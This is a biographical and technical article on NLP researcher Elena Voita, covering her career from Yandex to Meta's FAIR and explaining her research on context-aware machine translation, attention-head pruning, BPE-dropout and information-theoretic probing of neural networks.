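# Elena Voita: career and research from Yandex to Meta AI

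## Posts, degrees and dates

Elena Voita, who also publishes as Lena Voita, is a researcher in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. She is known for studying what the individual parts of translation systems and language models do, and what information these systems use to choose the next word. Researchers call this interpretability, or simply analysis. Voita worked on it at Yandex, the Russian search company, and during her PhD with Ivan Titov and Rico Sennrich. From late 2022 she continued at FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research laboratory, formerly Facebook AI Research. By her own account, she held that post until 2024.

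### Technical background

Much of Voita's research concerns machine translation, which changed methods in the mid-2010s. Statistical machine translation (SMT), the older approach, divided the labour. One model proposed translations for words and short phrases, another scored changes of word order, and a third, which engineers trained on target-language text alone, scored fluency. A search program then picked the sentence with the best weighted total. Neural machine translation (NMT) put a single network in place of all this, as Voita, Sennrich and Titov explain in *Language Modeling, Lexical Translation, Reordering* (2021). The network learns from pairs of sentences in two languages and writes its translation one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For a source sentence x and a translation y, the probability of the whole is a product over the tokens:

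p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) × …

Each factor depends on the source and on what the network has already written. Translations improved a great deal, but engineers could no longer look up separate scores for fluency or word order, because the network does not compute them. In her doctoral thesis, *Methods for natural language processing*, Voita counts this lack of interpretability as a major drawback of neural models.

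The network in most of these papers is the Transformer, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that modern language models also use. It encodes each token as a list of numbers, called the token's representation, and revises that list layer by layer. Each layer contains two kinds of block. In the attention block, several attention heads work in parallel, each moving information between positions in the text. For each token, a head computes weights that sum to one over the tokens available to it, then uses them to take a weighted average of information from those tokens. One head may give the most weight to the previous word, while another may give the most weight to a verb's subject when processing the verb.

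The feed-forward block handles each position separately. It consists of neurons, thousands of them in a large model. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation. In the simplest version, it outputs zero unless the sum is positive. If the sum is positive, the neuron adds its own fixed pattern of numbers to the representation, in proportion to the sum.

Translation researchers usually report quality in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a machine translation matches human reference translations. They calculate the share of the output's single words that also occur in the reference, do the same for sequences of two, three and four words, and take the geometric mean of the four shares. They lower the score if the output is too short. BLEU is crude, since a good translation that uses different words from the reference scores badly. Even so, a gain of a point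 or two can be enough to justify publishing a paper.

### Yandex

Voita spent four years at Yandex. She worked first at the core of Yandex Search, according to *Elena Voita*, a profile from the Yandex School of Data Analysis, the company's teaching programme. She then became a research scientist at Yandex Research, where she worked alongside the Yandex Translate team. She held the research post for two and a half of the four years, according to Stanford NLP's *NMT Analysis* (2021), the notice for a seminar she gave that March. That leaves about a year and a half for Search.

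Neither biography gives calendar years for the job, but other dates narrow them down. In her biography for Applied Machine Learning Days, a conference at EPFL in Lausanne in January 2020, Voita still described herself as a Yandex research scientist. By March 2021, Stanford NLP described her Yandex job as a past position. She therefore left between those dates, and counting back four years places her arrival between early 2016 and early 2017. This fits her own list of talks, which includes one with David Talbot at the Yandex Research Summit in Moscow in August 2018, on whether NMT "learns to solve NLP", and another with him there a year later.

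Voita's job at Yandex overlapped with her doctorate. Meta Research, on its page for her as a 2020 fellow, describes her as a Yandex research scientist during the first two years of her PhD, which would put the start of the PhD around 2018. She also taught and supervised students at Yandex. For 2019 alone, she lists two papers at ACL and two at EMNLP, both leading NLP conferences, and one at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference.

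### Two universities and one degree

Biographies of Voita from around 2020 place her at the University of Amsterdam, and later ones at the University of Edinburgh, most likely because her supervisor Titov worked at both. According to his *Bio*, he has taught in Amsterdam since 2013 and in Edinburgh since 2017, and is now a full professor at each. The University of Zurich's *Rico Sennrich* lists Sennrich as a lecturer at Edinburgh from 2017 to 2022 and a professor at Zurich from 2019, with no post in Amsterdam. Edinburgh was therefore the only university where both supervisors worked during her doctorate. Sennrich had done his doctoral research on statistical machine translation (SMT), the older method with which Voita later compared neural machine translation.

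Voita's listed affiliation appears to have shifted from Amsterdam to Edinburgh. In January 2020 the Lausanne biography described her as a PhD candidate at Amsterdam and a member of Edinburgh's NLP group. Meta Research likewise called her an Amsterdam student and "a frequent visitor" at Edinburgh. In March 2021 Stanford NLP introduced her as a student of both universities, as does the undated Yandex profile. In January 2023 *A Journey on Interpretability Methods in NLP*, a seminar notice from the Swedish research institute RISE, listed only Edinburgh, as does Voita's homepage.

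The degree is from the University of Edinburgh. Voita lists it that way, and her thesis is in the university's repository, the Edinburgh Research Archive. It is less certain whether she transferred from one university to the other or held a place at both for a time, since none of these biographies explains the change.

The year of the award is also missing from both Voita's homepage and Meta's profile of her. A version of her homepage from early 2022, which survives as a copy on another account, describes her as still a PhD student. By January 2023, RISE wrote that she "was" previously a PhD student. Her studies therefore seem to have ended during 2022, perhaps shortly before she started at FAIR that November. Universities often confer a doctorate months after the student has left, so 2022 is only a reasonable guess for the year of the degree.

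### The Facebook Fellowship

In January 2020, while still at Yandex, Voita won a Facebook Fellowship, an award for PhD students in computer science and related fields. According to Meta Research's *Announcing the recipients of the 2020 Facebook Fellowship awards* (2020), Facebook paid a fellow's tuition and fees for up to two academic years, plus a $42,000 stipend that included support for conference travel. It also invited the fellows to a summit at its headquarters in Menlo Park, California, to meet one another and the company's researchers.

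The company received 1,876 applications from more than 100 universities, over twice as many as the year before, and chose 36 fellows, just under 2 per cent. It grouped the awards by research area, and the two in natural language processing (NLP) went to Alane Suhr of Cornell University and Voita, whom it listed under Amsterdam. Three other students in that area were finalists. The announcement does not break down applications by area, so the acceptance rate in NLP may have been higher or lower than the overall rate.

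In the early-2022 copy of her homepage, Voita dates the fellowship 2020–2022, which matches the two-year limit. She became an employee only when she joined the laboratory of Facebook, by then renamed Meta, almost three years after winning the award.

### Lisbon and FAIR

From February to July 2022, Voita was a visiting student at Instituto Superior Técnico, the engineering school of the University of Lisbon. André Martins, whose group there is called SARDINE Lab, hosted her. In 2023 she published a study of translation errors with Martins and Nuno Guerreiro.

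Voita started as a research scientist at FAIR in November 2022, according to the news list on her homepage. In the Swedish seminar notice of January 2023, RISE likewise described her as having "joined recently". Meta lists her location as London. Her papers at FAIR first covered translation errors, then turned in 2024 to the inner workings of large language models.

### Service to the field

Voita was president of SIGREP, the special interest group on representation learning within the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), from 2022 to 2024. The ACL is the main scientific society for NLP, and SIGREP focuses on how networks learn useful representations of words and sentences. Voita served on the programme committee of the group's regular workshop, RepL4NLP, in 2020 and gave a keynote there in August 2021. During her presidency, she was one of thirteen editors of the workshop's 2023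 proceedings. The ACL Anthology, the society's open archive of papers, lists her as *Lena Voita* for that volume.

She also rose through the reviewing system of the field's conferences. Reviewers assess individual papers, area chairs weigh the reviews for a batch of them, and senior area chairs oversee a whole subject area and recommend what to accept. Voita began as a reviewer and won "outstanding reviewer" awards from EMNLP in 2019 and from ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2021. She was an area chair at EMNLP in 2022 and 2023 and at ACL in 2023, among others. She first served as a senior area chair at AACL-IJCNLP 2022, the society's Asia-Pacific conference, and did so again in 2024 at ACL and its European counterpart, EACL. The 2024 appointments are a fair sign of her standing, since programme chairs usually choose people whose judgement they already trust.

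In 2020, while still a student, Voita gave invited talks at MIT, Carnegie Mellon University, DeepMind and Google Research in Berlin. In December 2022, a month after starting at FAIR, she gave a keynote at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analyzing neural networks in NLP.

### Since 2024

Sources disagree about what Voita does now. On her homepage, as copied on 8 January 2026, she dates her time at FAIR to 2022–2024, and her only entry for 2025 is "Currently on sabbatical". She names no employer or host for the sabbatical. The 2024 end date suggests that her post at Meta has ended, but "sabbatical" often means leave from a job that a person still holds, so she might have kept some tie to the company.

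However, Meta AI's staff profile, *Elena Voita*, still described her as a research scientist at FAIR on 6 May 2026. The newest paper on it dates from August 2024, so probably nobody has updated the profile since. Titov's research group page, *Lab*, had "Meta AI" beside her name in June 2026, but in a list of past members. Such lists often record where people went after leaving and then go out of date. Neither page is good evidence against the dates that Voita published herself.

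Her publication record is weak evidence for the same conclusion. As of 8 September 2026, the ACL Anthology's main author page for her, *Elena Voita*, listed nothing later than 2024. That would fit a break from research, but the archive covers mainly NLP venues and would miss a paper at a general machine learning conference. A gap in publications also doesn't show who employs her. Her own latest statement, from January 2026, is that she is a former FAIR researcher on sabbatical. Meta's profile and Titov's list are both later, but neither names a new post.

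## Translation research and teaching at Yandex

In the 2010s, most translation systems handled one sentence at a time. Voita's earliest listed papers, from 2018, deal with the mistakes this causes. In 2019 she studied the attention heads inside the Transformer, and then how translation systems split words into pieces.

### Pronouns and the previous sentence

*Context-Aware Neural Machine Translation Learns Anaphora Resolution* (Voita et al., 2018) presents a translation model that can use the sentence before the one it is translating. Voita wrote the paper with Pavel Serdyukov, who worked with her at Yandex, and her supervisors, Sennrich and Titov. The slides for their talk use the example "It has 48 columns". The Russian for "it has" depends on the noun that "it" replaces: *u nego* for a masculine or neuter noun, *u neyo* for a feminine one and *u nikh* for a plural. "Columns" is also ambiguous,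 since Russian has one word for the columns of a building and another for those of a table. The previous sentence, "Under the cathedral lies the antique chapel", shows that "it" is the chapel and that the columns are part of a building. The Russian word for chapel is feminine, so the translation begins *u neyo*. "Chapel" is the antecedent of "it", and anaphora resolution means matching pronouns to their antecedents.

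Engineers working on statistical machine translation had written special rules and features for such cases. With a neural network, they could simply supply the extra sentence and hope that training would do the rest. Scores sometimes improved, but it was hard to tell what the network had taken from the context. Voita and her co-authors therefore gave the context only one way in. One encoder processed the source sentence and another processed the previous sentence, and the two shared all but their last layer. In the last layer of the source encoder, each word had two attention outputs, one computed over its own sentence and one over the context. A gate mixed them:

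c = g × c_source + (1 − g) × c_context

The network computed g, a list of numbers between 0 and 1, from the two outputs. Where g was close to 1, almost nothing from the context got through. The rest of the translation model could access the previous sentence only through this layer, so the researchers could examine the layer's attention weights without missing another route for context.

They trained the model on 2 million examples from English and Russian film subtitles. It scored 30.14 BLEU, against 29.46 for an ordinary Transformer. When they replaced the context with a random sentence at test time, the score fell to 29.69, so most of the gain depended on having the right sentence. A version that used the following sentence scored 29.31, no better than the ordinary Transformer. This suggests the benefit did not come from knowing the topic, because the following sentence usually shares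 the topic but seldom contains the antecedent of a pronoun.

The attention weights gave more direct evidence. Most of the attention to context went to the markers at the start and end of the sentence, which the researchers interpreted as equivalent to ignoring the context. Excluding those markers and punctuation, "it" had the highest average attention to context of any source word, with "you" and "I" also near the top. Translating these two words into Russian can require context because Russian has informal, polite and plural forms of "you", and a past-tense verb used with "I" must agree with the speaker's gender.

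To check whether the attention picked out the right noun, the researchers collected sentences in which "it" referred to a noun in the previous sentence, according to Stanford's CoreNLP software. Many of those previous sentences contained only one noun, so a rule of always choosing the last noun did well, agreeing with CoreNLP 72 per cent of the time, against 69 per cent for the attention. When there were several nouns to choose from, the attention agreed with CoreNLP 58 per cent of the time and the last-noun rule 52 per cent. The researchers then asked people to mark the antecedent in 500 of these harder cases. Where the annotators found one, the highest attention weight fell on it 72 per cent of the time. CoreNLP, which was built for the task, was right 77 per cent of the time, and the last-noun rule 54 per cent.

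Attention weights alone don't prove that the network used the noun, but the translations improved where information about the noun should help. The context model gained 4.8 BLEU over the ordinary Transformer when the correct Russian pronoun was feminine, but only 0.3 when it was masculine, because the ordinary model already tended to produce masculine pronouns.

### Good sentences that do not fit together

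Matching pronouns to their antecedents was a small part of the problem. In *When a Good Translation is Wrong in Context*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) had a sentence-by-sentence model translate 2,000 pairs of consecutive subtitles from English into Russian. Annotators first judged each translation alone. If both were good, they judged the two together, and marked the pair as bad only if no further context could have made it acceptable. They found 211 pairs with at least one bad sentence, and another 140 in which both sentences were good alone but bad together. Checking only single sentences would therefore have missed about 40 per cent of the faulty pairs.

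Three kinds of error made up 80 per cent of those 140 pairs:

- **Deixis (37 per cent)** covers words such as "I", "you" and "here", whose meaning depends on who is speaking, to whom and where. In most of these errors, the model addressed the same person with the polite "you" in one sentence and the informal "you" in the next.
- **Ellipsis (29 per cent)** is the omission of words that a listener can supply. After "you saw what happened", the model translated "We all did" as "We all wanted". Russian cannot use "did" in this way and has to repeat the verb "saw".
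- **Lexical cohesion (14 per cent)** here means repeating the same word for the same thing. The model called a character *Dzhuliya* in one sentence and *Yuliya* in the next, although both are acceptable versions of "Julia".

Anaphora, the subject of the 2018 paper, accounted for 6 per cent. These shares come from only 140 pairs. Film dialogue is also full of "I" and "you", so news articles or manuals would probably have a different mix.

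The researchers then built test sets with 6,000 examples, of which 3,000 test deixis, 2,000 lexical cohesion and 1,000 ellipsis. Each example pairs a correct translation with one or more versions that are wrong only in context. A system passes if it gives the correct version the highest score. The deixis set is symmetrical, so any system without access to the context scores exactly 50 per cent.

They also proposed a system that translates in two passes. An ordinary Transformer, trained on 6 million sentence pairs, produces a draft. A second decoder revises the draft using up to three previous sentences and their translations. Only 1.5 million of the 6 million pairs had the context needed to train this decoder. For half of its training, the researchers gave it drafts from the first model. For the other half, they gave it correct translations with a fifth of the tokens replaced at random, so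 that it would learn to leave most of a draft unchanged. They compared the system with the ordinary Transformer and with a Transformer that received all the sentences joined together.

| | Ordinary Transformer | Joined sentences | Two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deixis (% correct) | 50.0 | 83.5 | 81.6 |
| Lexical cohesion (% correct) | 45.9 | 47.5 | 58.1 |
| Ellipsis, word endings (% correct) | 53.0 | 76.2 | 72.2 |
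| Ellipsis, choice of verb (% correct) | 28.4 | 76.6 | 80.0 |
| BLEU | 32.40 | 31.56 | 32.38 |

Joining the sentences was slightly better on two of the four tests, but it lowered BLEU by almost a point. The two-pass system kept the BLEU score of the ordinary model and was the only one of the three to improve much on lexical cohesion, though its 58 per cent is still low. The tests measure which of several ready-made translations a system scores highest, not how often it would produce the right one itself. BLEU misses much of what they measure. The first and last systems in the table differ by 0.02 BLEU but by more than 50 percentage points on the choice of verb.

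Voita lists two more papers on context from these years. A 2018 paper with Mathias Müller, Annette Rios and Sennrich presented a large test set for pronoun translation. *Context-Aware Monolingual Repair for Neural Machine Translation*, written with Sennrich and Titov, appeared at EMNLP 2019.

### Which attention heads matter

In 2019, the standard Transformer for translation had six encoder layers with eight attention heads each, or 48 encoder heads. Researchers who studied attention often averaged over all the heads, which hides differences between them. Voita and her co-authors examined the heads one by one in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019). The co-authors were David Talbot and Fedor Moiseev, both at Yandex, and again Sennrich and Titov. They trained models to translate English into Russian, German and French on data from WMT, an annual translation competition, and one English-Russian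 model on subtitles.

They first measured each head's importance by attribution, which divides a prediction into shares. The method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the score of the model's top-ranked token and works backwards. Each neuron passes its share of the score back to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed. If one input contributed 3 to a neuron's sum and another 1, the first gets three quarters of that neuron's share. The total stays the same from layer to layer. The team added up the shares of the neurons in each head and averaged over many predictions. In every layer, a few heads had much larger shares than the rest. The calculation ignores the network's non-linear activation functions, so the shares are approximate.

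Next, the team looked at where the important heads put their attention and found three roles.

A **positional head** gives its largest weight to the same relative position at least 90 per cent of the time. In practice, that position is the previous or next token.

A **syntactic head** links grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Because such words are often a typical distance apart, the team compared each head with a rule that always picks the most common distance, and counted a head as syntactic only if it was at least 10 per cent more accurate. In the English-Russian WMT model, the best head found a verb's object 78 per cent of the time, against 41 per cent for the rule. For a noun and its adjective, the figures were 74 and 72 per cent, so position explains nearly all of that result.

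The **rare-word head** gives its largest weight to the least frequent tokens in the sentence. Every model had one in the first layer, where it was by far the most important head. In the subtitle model, it gave the rarest token the most weight in 66 per cent of sentences, not counting those made up entirely of very common tokens.

### Removing heads

The unimportant heads might still have done something useful that was hard to describe. To find out, the team multiplied the output of each head by a gate, a single number that is the same for every sentence:

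MultiHead = Concat(g₁ × head₁, …, g₈ × head₈) × W

Here, Concat places the eight outputs side by side, and W is a matrix that combines them. A head whose gate is 0 contributes nothing. Ideally, training would penalize the number of nonzero gates, called the L0 norm. But this number changes in whole steps, and training needs a quantity that changes smoothly.

The team therefore made each gate random during training. They drew it from a distribution between 0 and 1, called Hard Concrete, that has some probability of giving exactly 0 and some of giving exactly 1. The chance that a gate is open does change smoothly, and adding up these chances gives the expected number of open gates. The full training loss was

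L(θ, φ) = L_xent(θ, φ) + λ × Σᵢ (1 − P(gᵢ = 0 | φᵢ))

L_xent is the usual translation loss, which falls as the model gives the reference translation a higher probability. θ is the network's weights, and φᵢ is the parameters of gate i's distribution. A larger λ closes more gates. The team started from a fully trained model and, when pruning the encoder, kept the decoder fixed so that it could not compensate for the removed heads. Almost every gate ended up either open or closed, so the team could delete the heads whose gates had closed.

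On the English-Russian WMT data, Voita and her co-authors removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads and lost 0.15 BLEU. On subtitles, which have shorter and simpler sentences, they kept four heads and lost 0.25 BLEU. Heads with a recognisable role tended to be removed last, and a model with 17 encoder heads still had heads in all three roles.

These results show that a Transformer can translate about as well by BLEU without most of its encoder heads, after further training. The removed heads may still have mattered in the original model, because the encoder kept learning while the gates closed and the remaining heads could take over lost functions. With few heads left, for example, positional heads began to track syntax as well. Extra heads also seem to help while a model is learning. An English-Russian model pruned throughout from 144 heads to 36 scored 29.06 BLEU, while one with the same 36 heads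 from the start scored 28.56. Two systems with equal BLEU scores can also differ a great deal, as the subtitle tests of the same year showed.

In a blog post about the paper, Voita points to a study by Paul Michel, Omer Levy and Graham Neubig that also found that heads vary greatly in importance. Recent theory tries to explain why the same network should have both specialised and removable heads. According to *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025), spreading a limited number of dimensions over several heads reduces interference between the relations a network has to store, but a head with too few dimensions cannot represent a relation properly. The paper also cites 2025 work that again trained gates on heads and found that a head may help or interfere depending on the context, which makes a fixed label such as "syntactic head" look too simple.

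*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) studies a simplified mathematical model of attention. With ordinary attention, a head's weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to still adds noise. In variants that relax this constraint, the model needed roughly one head for each hidden feature in the data, and removing the rest did little harm. That agrees with the 2019 result, although nobody can count the features of a real language as precisely. In 2024, Voita studied the roles of heads again, this time in the language model Llama 2.

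### BPE-dropout

Translation systems cannot store every possible word, so they split rare ones into pieces. The usual method is byte pair encoding (BPE), which Sennrich, Barry Haddow and Alexandra Birch brought to neural translation in 2016. It starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair in the training text, keeping a ranked list of the merges. To segment a new word, it applies those merges in order of rank. The word "unrelated" might go through these steps:

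u·n·r·e·l·a·t·e·d → u·n·re·l·a·t·e·d → u·n·re·l·at·e·d → u·n·re·l·at·ed → un·re·l·at·ed → un·re·l·ated → un·rel·ated → un·related → unrelated

BPE splits a given word the same way every time, so a network that only ever meets "unrelated" as one token has little chance to learn that it contains "un" and "related". In *BPE-Dropout* (ACL 2020), Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita (2019) proposed a small change. At each merge step during training, the program ignores each available merge with probability p, usually 0.1. If it skips the merge of "rel" and "ated" when no other merge is available, the word stays as un·rel·ated. At other times it may come out as un·relat·ed or u·n·relate·d. After training, p goes back to 0 and the system uses ordinary BPE.

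Taku Kudo had already trained translation models on varying segmentations in 2018, but his method needed a separate language model to produce them. BPE-dropout beat ordinary BPE in all twelve tests, by up to 2.3 BLEU. It beat Kudo's method in eight of them by up to 0.9 BLEU, roughly tied in three, and did worse in one, English to Japanese.

BPE-dropout helps most when data is scarce. With 250,000 English-French sentence pairs, the gain was about 1.5 BLEU. With 16 million pairs, it was under 0.5 when the researchers varied only the English side, and varying both languages made the translations worse. Training took longer in all twelve main tests, from 7 per cent more steps to over two and a half times as many. The models were better at translating text with spelling mistakes, even though they had not been trained on any. When the researchers put random typing errors into about a tenth of the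 source words, models trained with BPE-dropout scored 1.6 to 2.3 BLEU higher than those trained without it, even with plenty of training data. *MaxMatch-Dropout* (2022) later applied the same idea to WordPiece, the method that Google's language model BERT uses to split words, and improved BERT's results.

### Students and colleagues

According to the Yandex School of Data Analysis, Voita supervised bachelor's and master's students at Yandex, some of them interns and others from the company's academic supervision programme. The school says this work led to publications at ACL and NeurIPS but does not name the students.

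Dmitrii Emelianenko is the co-author most likely to have been one of these students. Voita lists only one NeurIPS paper, *Sequence Modeling with Unconstrained Generation Order* (2019), with Emelianenko as first author and Serdyukov as third. *BPE-Dropout* lists Emelianenko under both Yandex and the Higher School of Economics in Moscow. It lists Ivan Provilkov under Yandex and the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, and the attention-head paper gives the same two affiliations for Moiseev. Both papers appeared at ACL, so either could be the one the school refers to. However, a university affiliation does not prove that someone was a student or that Voita supervised them.

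Voita also worked with Max Ryabinin, Sergei Popov and Liudmila Prokhorenkova on a 2020 paper about word meaning. Most systems represent a word as a point in space, but the four researchers made each word a node in a network and measured the distance between two words as the shortest path between them. According to the ACL Anthology, their method did substantially better than the usual one on tests of word similarity and analogy.

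### Teaching

Voita has taught natural language processing at the Yandex School of Data Analysis since autumn 2018, and in its Israel branch from 2022, according to her *NLP Course For You*. Yandex's *Welcome Learners* (2019) describes the school as a free master's-level programme in computer science. The course's code and exercises are public, and by May 2025 more than 10,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had bookmarked them, according to Ecosyste.ms' *YSDA course in Natural Language Processing*.

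*NLP Course For You* is Voita's free online version for people studying alone. The main lectures cover word representations, text classification, language modelling, translation with attention, and transfer learning (reusing a trained model for a new task). Readers can step through animated diagrams and play small language games. In exercises on "research thinking", Voita describes a method and asks readers to look for its flaws or suggest improvements before they see what researchers tried.

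Each lecture also has a section on analysis and interpretability, with research on what the method being taught learns. Other courses often leave this subject to a separate lecture at the end or omit it. Voita justifies including it by noting that ACL and EMNLP have had a dedicated area for such papers since 2020, which she calls "one more confirmation that analysis is an integral part of NLP".

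## Doctoral research on what networks learn

Voita's doctoral thesis combines her work on pronouns and attention heads with four later studies, all written with Titov and three also with Sennrich. She gives a practical motive for the research, writing that the hidden decision-making of neural networks makes goals like "trust, reliability and safety" harder to achieve.

She chose translation as her main case because older systems had to solve many other language tasks in order to translate. Their engineers had already decided which abilities translation requires, so she could look for the same abilities in a neural network. Two of the four studies do this, one by measuring how much a translation depends on the source sentence and the other by following the order in which abilities appear during training. The other two, from 2019 and 2020, apply to any network and deal with the information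 in its representations.

### How information changes between layers

In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) compared three networks that had the same design, training text and starting weights and differed only in their training task. One learned to translate. Another was a left-to-right language model, which predicts the next token from the earlier ones. The third was a masked language model, the type BERT made popular. The researchers selected 15 per cent of its input tokens, hid or replaced most of them, and trained the network to predict the originals from the words on both sides.

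At the bottom of a Transformer, a token's representation contains only the token's identity and its position. To find out how much of the identity survives at each layer, the researchers estimated mutual information:

I(token; representation) = H(token) − H(token | representation)

H is entropy, or average uncertainty in bits. If a token can always be identified from its representation, the last term is zero and the layer has lost no information about the token. Each representation is a list of 512 numbers that almost never repeats exactly, so the researchers could not count how often it occurs with a given token. Instead, they took 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens, sorted their representations at each layer into 10,000 clusters, and used the clusters in place of the exact numbers.

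In the left-to-right model, information about the current token fell steadily from layer to layer, while information about the next token grew. The translation network lost much less information about the current token, presumably because the decoder still needs it to translate the word. In the masked model, information about the token fell at first and then recovered in the top two layers. Voita and her co-authors interpret this as two phases, in which the lower layers mix in context and lose information about the exact token, and the upper layers then rebuild it. A representation can regain lost information because attention brings it in from other positions.

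The researchers acknowledge that estimates of mutual information are unreliable for long lists of numbers, so they checked the result another way. They mixed 1,000 occurrences of a word, such as "is", with 9,000 occurrences of words that a network might confuse with it, such as "are" and "was". They then counted how many of each representation's nearest neighbours belonged to the same word. The curves had almost the same shape as before. In a similar test with grammatical tags, the left-to-right model first gained information about the structure of the preceding words, then lost it as information about the following words built up.

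The study also casts doubt on one of Voita's own earlier findings. In the first layer of the translation network, rare tokens had an extreme influence on other tokens, which fits the rare-word attention head she had found there. This extreme influence disappeared when the researchers replaced a tenth of the input tokens at random during training. They concluded that the rare-word head probably resulted from overfitting, meaning that the network had learned quirks of its training data.

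They also suggested why masked models were then the better starting point for other language tasks. Their hypothesis was that the top layers of a left-to-right model have lost much of the information about the current word and contain only an uncertain prediction of the next one. They did not train the models on other tasks to test this.

### Why a probe's accuracy can mislead

A more common way to study representations is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property, such as part of speech, from the representations. If the probe is accurate, researchers conclude that the representations encode the property, but the probe may have learned the task by itself. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang tested for this by giving each word a random part of speech and keeping it the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn such labels only by memorizing the label for each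 word.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), Voita and Titov repeated the test on ELMo, an influential language model from 2018. At ELMo's bottom layer, which represents each word without its context, the probe was 93.7 per cent accurate on real parts of speech and 96.3 per cent accurate on random ones. The random labels were easier to predict there because they depend only on the word, whereas "run" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence. But anyone judging by accuracy alone would conclude that the layer encodes random labels better than parts of speech.

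Earlier researchers had dealt with this by shrinking the probe or its training set until the probe scored higher on real labels than on random ones. In a blog post, Voita (2020) objects that settings tuned on one task may not suit another. She wanted a method that "does not require a human to tell it what to say".

### Measuring description length

The method she and Titov proposed treats probing as a problem of sending data. Alice and Bob both have the representations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a model that gives the correct label probability p, sending the label takes −log₂ p bits, so better predictions make the message shorter. The total number of bits is the description length, and the method is known as minimum description length (MDL) probing.

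Bob also needs the model. Online coding solves this without sending it. Alice and Bob agree in advance on the probe's design, its random starting weights and the training procedure. Alice sends a first block of labels with no predictions to help her, and both then train the same probe on that block. She uses the probe to encode the next block, they train again on everything sent so far, and so on:

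L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(block i + 1 | its representations), for i = 1, …, S − 1

Here K is the number of possible labels, t₁ is the size of the first block, S is the number of blocks, and θᵢ are the weights of the probe trained on the first i blocks.

Take an invented example with 400 labels of four kinds. Sent uniformly, each label costs log₂ 4 = 2 bits, or 800 bits in all. With online coding:

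- The first 100 labels still cost 2 bits each, or 200 bits.
- A probe trained on them gives the next 100 correct labels an average probability of 0.5. They cost 1 bit each, or 100 bits.
- A probe trained on all 200 gives the last 200 correct labels an average probability of 0.8. They cost about 0.32 bits each, or 64 bits.

The total is about 364 bits, less than half of 800. (The averages are geometric means, because code lengths are logarithms.) If the pattern were harder to learn and the first probe could only guess, the second block would take 200 bits and the total would be 464, even with an equally good last probe. Description length thus depends on both how quickly a probe learns and how good it becomes.

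In the ELMo experiment, the difference between real and random labels was large at every layer:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real labels (%) | Accuracy, random labels (%) | Online code, real labels (kilobits) | Online code, random labels (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (bottom) | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At the bottom layer, the random labels took 75 per cent more bits than the real ones, even though the probe predicted them more accurately. Voita and Titov also tried ten versions of the probe on this layer. Eight were more accurate on the random labels, but all ten gave a shorter description length for the real ones.

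They got similar results from a second method, variational coding, in which Alice sends the probe as well as the labels:

L_var = KL(β ‖ α) − E_θ∼β [Σᵢ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

α is a distribution over the probe's weights that Alice and Bob agree on beforehand, and β is the distribution after training. The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, is the cost of the probe. The second is the expected cost of the labels yᵢ given the representations xᵢ. The version that Voita and Titov used also deletes neurons the probe can do without. At the bottom layer, the probe's two hidden layers began with 1,000 neurons each. They shrank to 33 and 49 for the real labels, but only to 214 and 137 for the random ones.

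Voita and Titov also compared the trained ELMo with a version that kept its bottom layer but had random weights above it. A part-of-speech probe on layer 1 was 95.7 per cent accurate with the random weights, against 97.8 per cent for the trained network, while the online code grew from 192 to 294 kilobits. The probe's error rate still nearly doubled, from 2.2 to 4.3 per cent, so this comparison is weaker evidence for preferring description length to accuracy than the experiment with random labels.

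### What a probe leaves open

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argued against limiting probes to simple ones. It recommended the best-performing probe available, however complex, because it gives a tighter estimate of the information in the representation. That is the right choice for measuring how much information there is. But a network computes its representations from the sentence, so they cannot contain more information about the sentence's grammar than the sentence itself does. Description length is a better measure of what the network has made easier to find, because it takes into account the effort of extraction.

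A more basic objection to both approaches is that a probe can show that information is present, but not that the network uses it. The upper layers of the partly random ELMo had never learned to do anything with parts of speech, yet a probe could identify parts of speech from those layers with 95.7 per cent accuracy. Defenders of MDL probing can reply that a short code shows the information is easy to extract, so later layers could use it without much computation. This makes it more plausible that the network uses the information, but does not establish it. To establish it, researchers have to change something inside the network or its input and see whether the output changes, as Voita did in 2018 when she replaced the context sentence with a random one.

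Researchers still use the method. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) both include an MDL probe and credit Voita and Titov. They contain the same description of the probe, so they are probably part of one line of work.

### Source and target contributions

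The third study comes closer to showing which information a model uses. A neural translation model generates each word from the source sentence and the words it has already generated, called the target prefix. If the prefix has too much influence, the model may produce a hallucination, a fluent translation whose content is unrelated to the source.

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, measured the balance with layer-wise relevance propagation, the attribution method that Voita had used to rank attention heads. This time they traced each prediction all the way back to the input tokens. The method's conservation rule keeps the total in every layer equal to f, the score of the top-ranked token:

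f = Σᵢ Rᵢ(top layer) = … = Σᵢ Rᵢ(input)

Rᵢ is the relevance of neuron i, its share of the score. The shares of the input tokens are therefore proportions of the whole. Many other attribution methods give each token an importance score, but these scores do not add up to a fixed total.

To keep every share positive, the researchers counted only the inputs that pushed a neuron's sum upwards. An input that lowered the sum got no share of that neuron's relevance. In the decoder, part of the relevance passes to the encoder at every layer, and from there down to the source tokens. After setting the total to 1, the researchers added up the shares on each side:

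R(source) + R(prefix) = 1

The first word has no prefix, so the source contribution is 1. It then falls as the translation grows, dropping sharply at the end-of-sentence marker.

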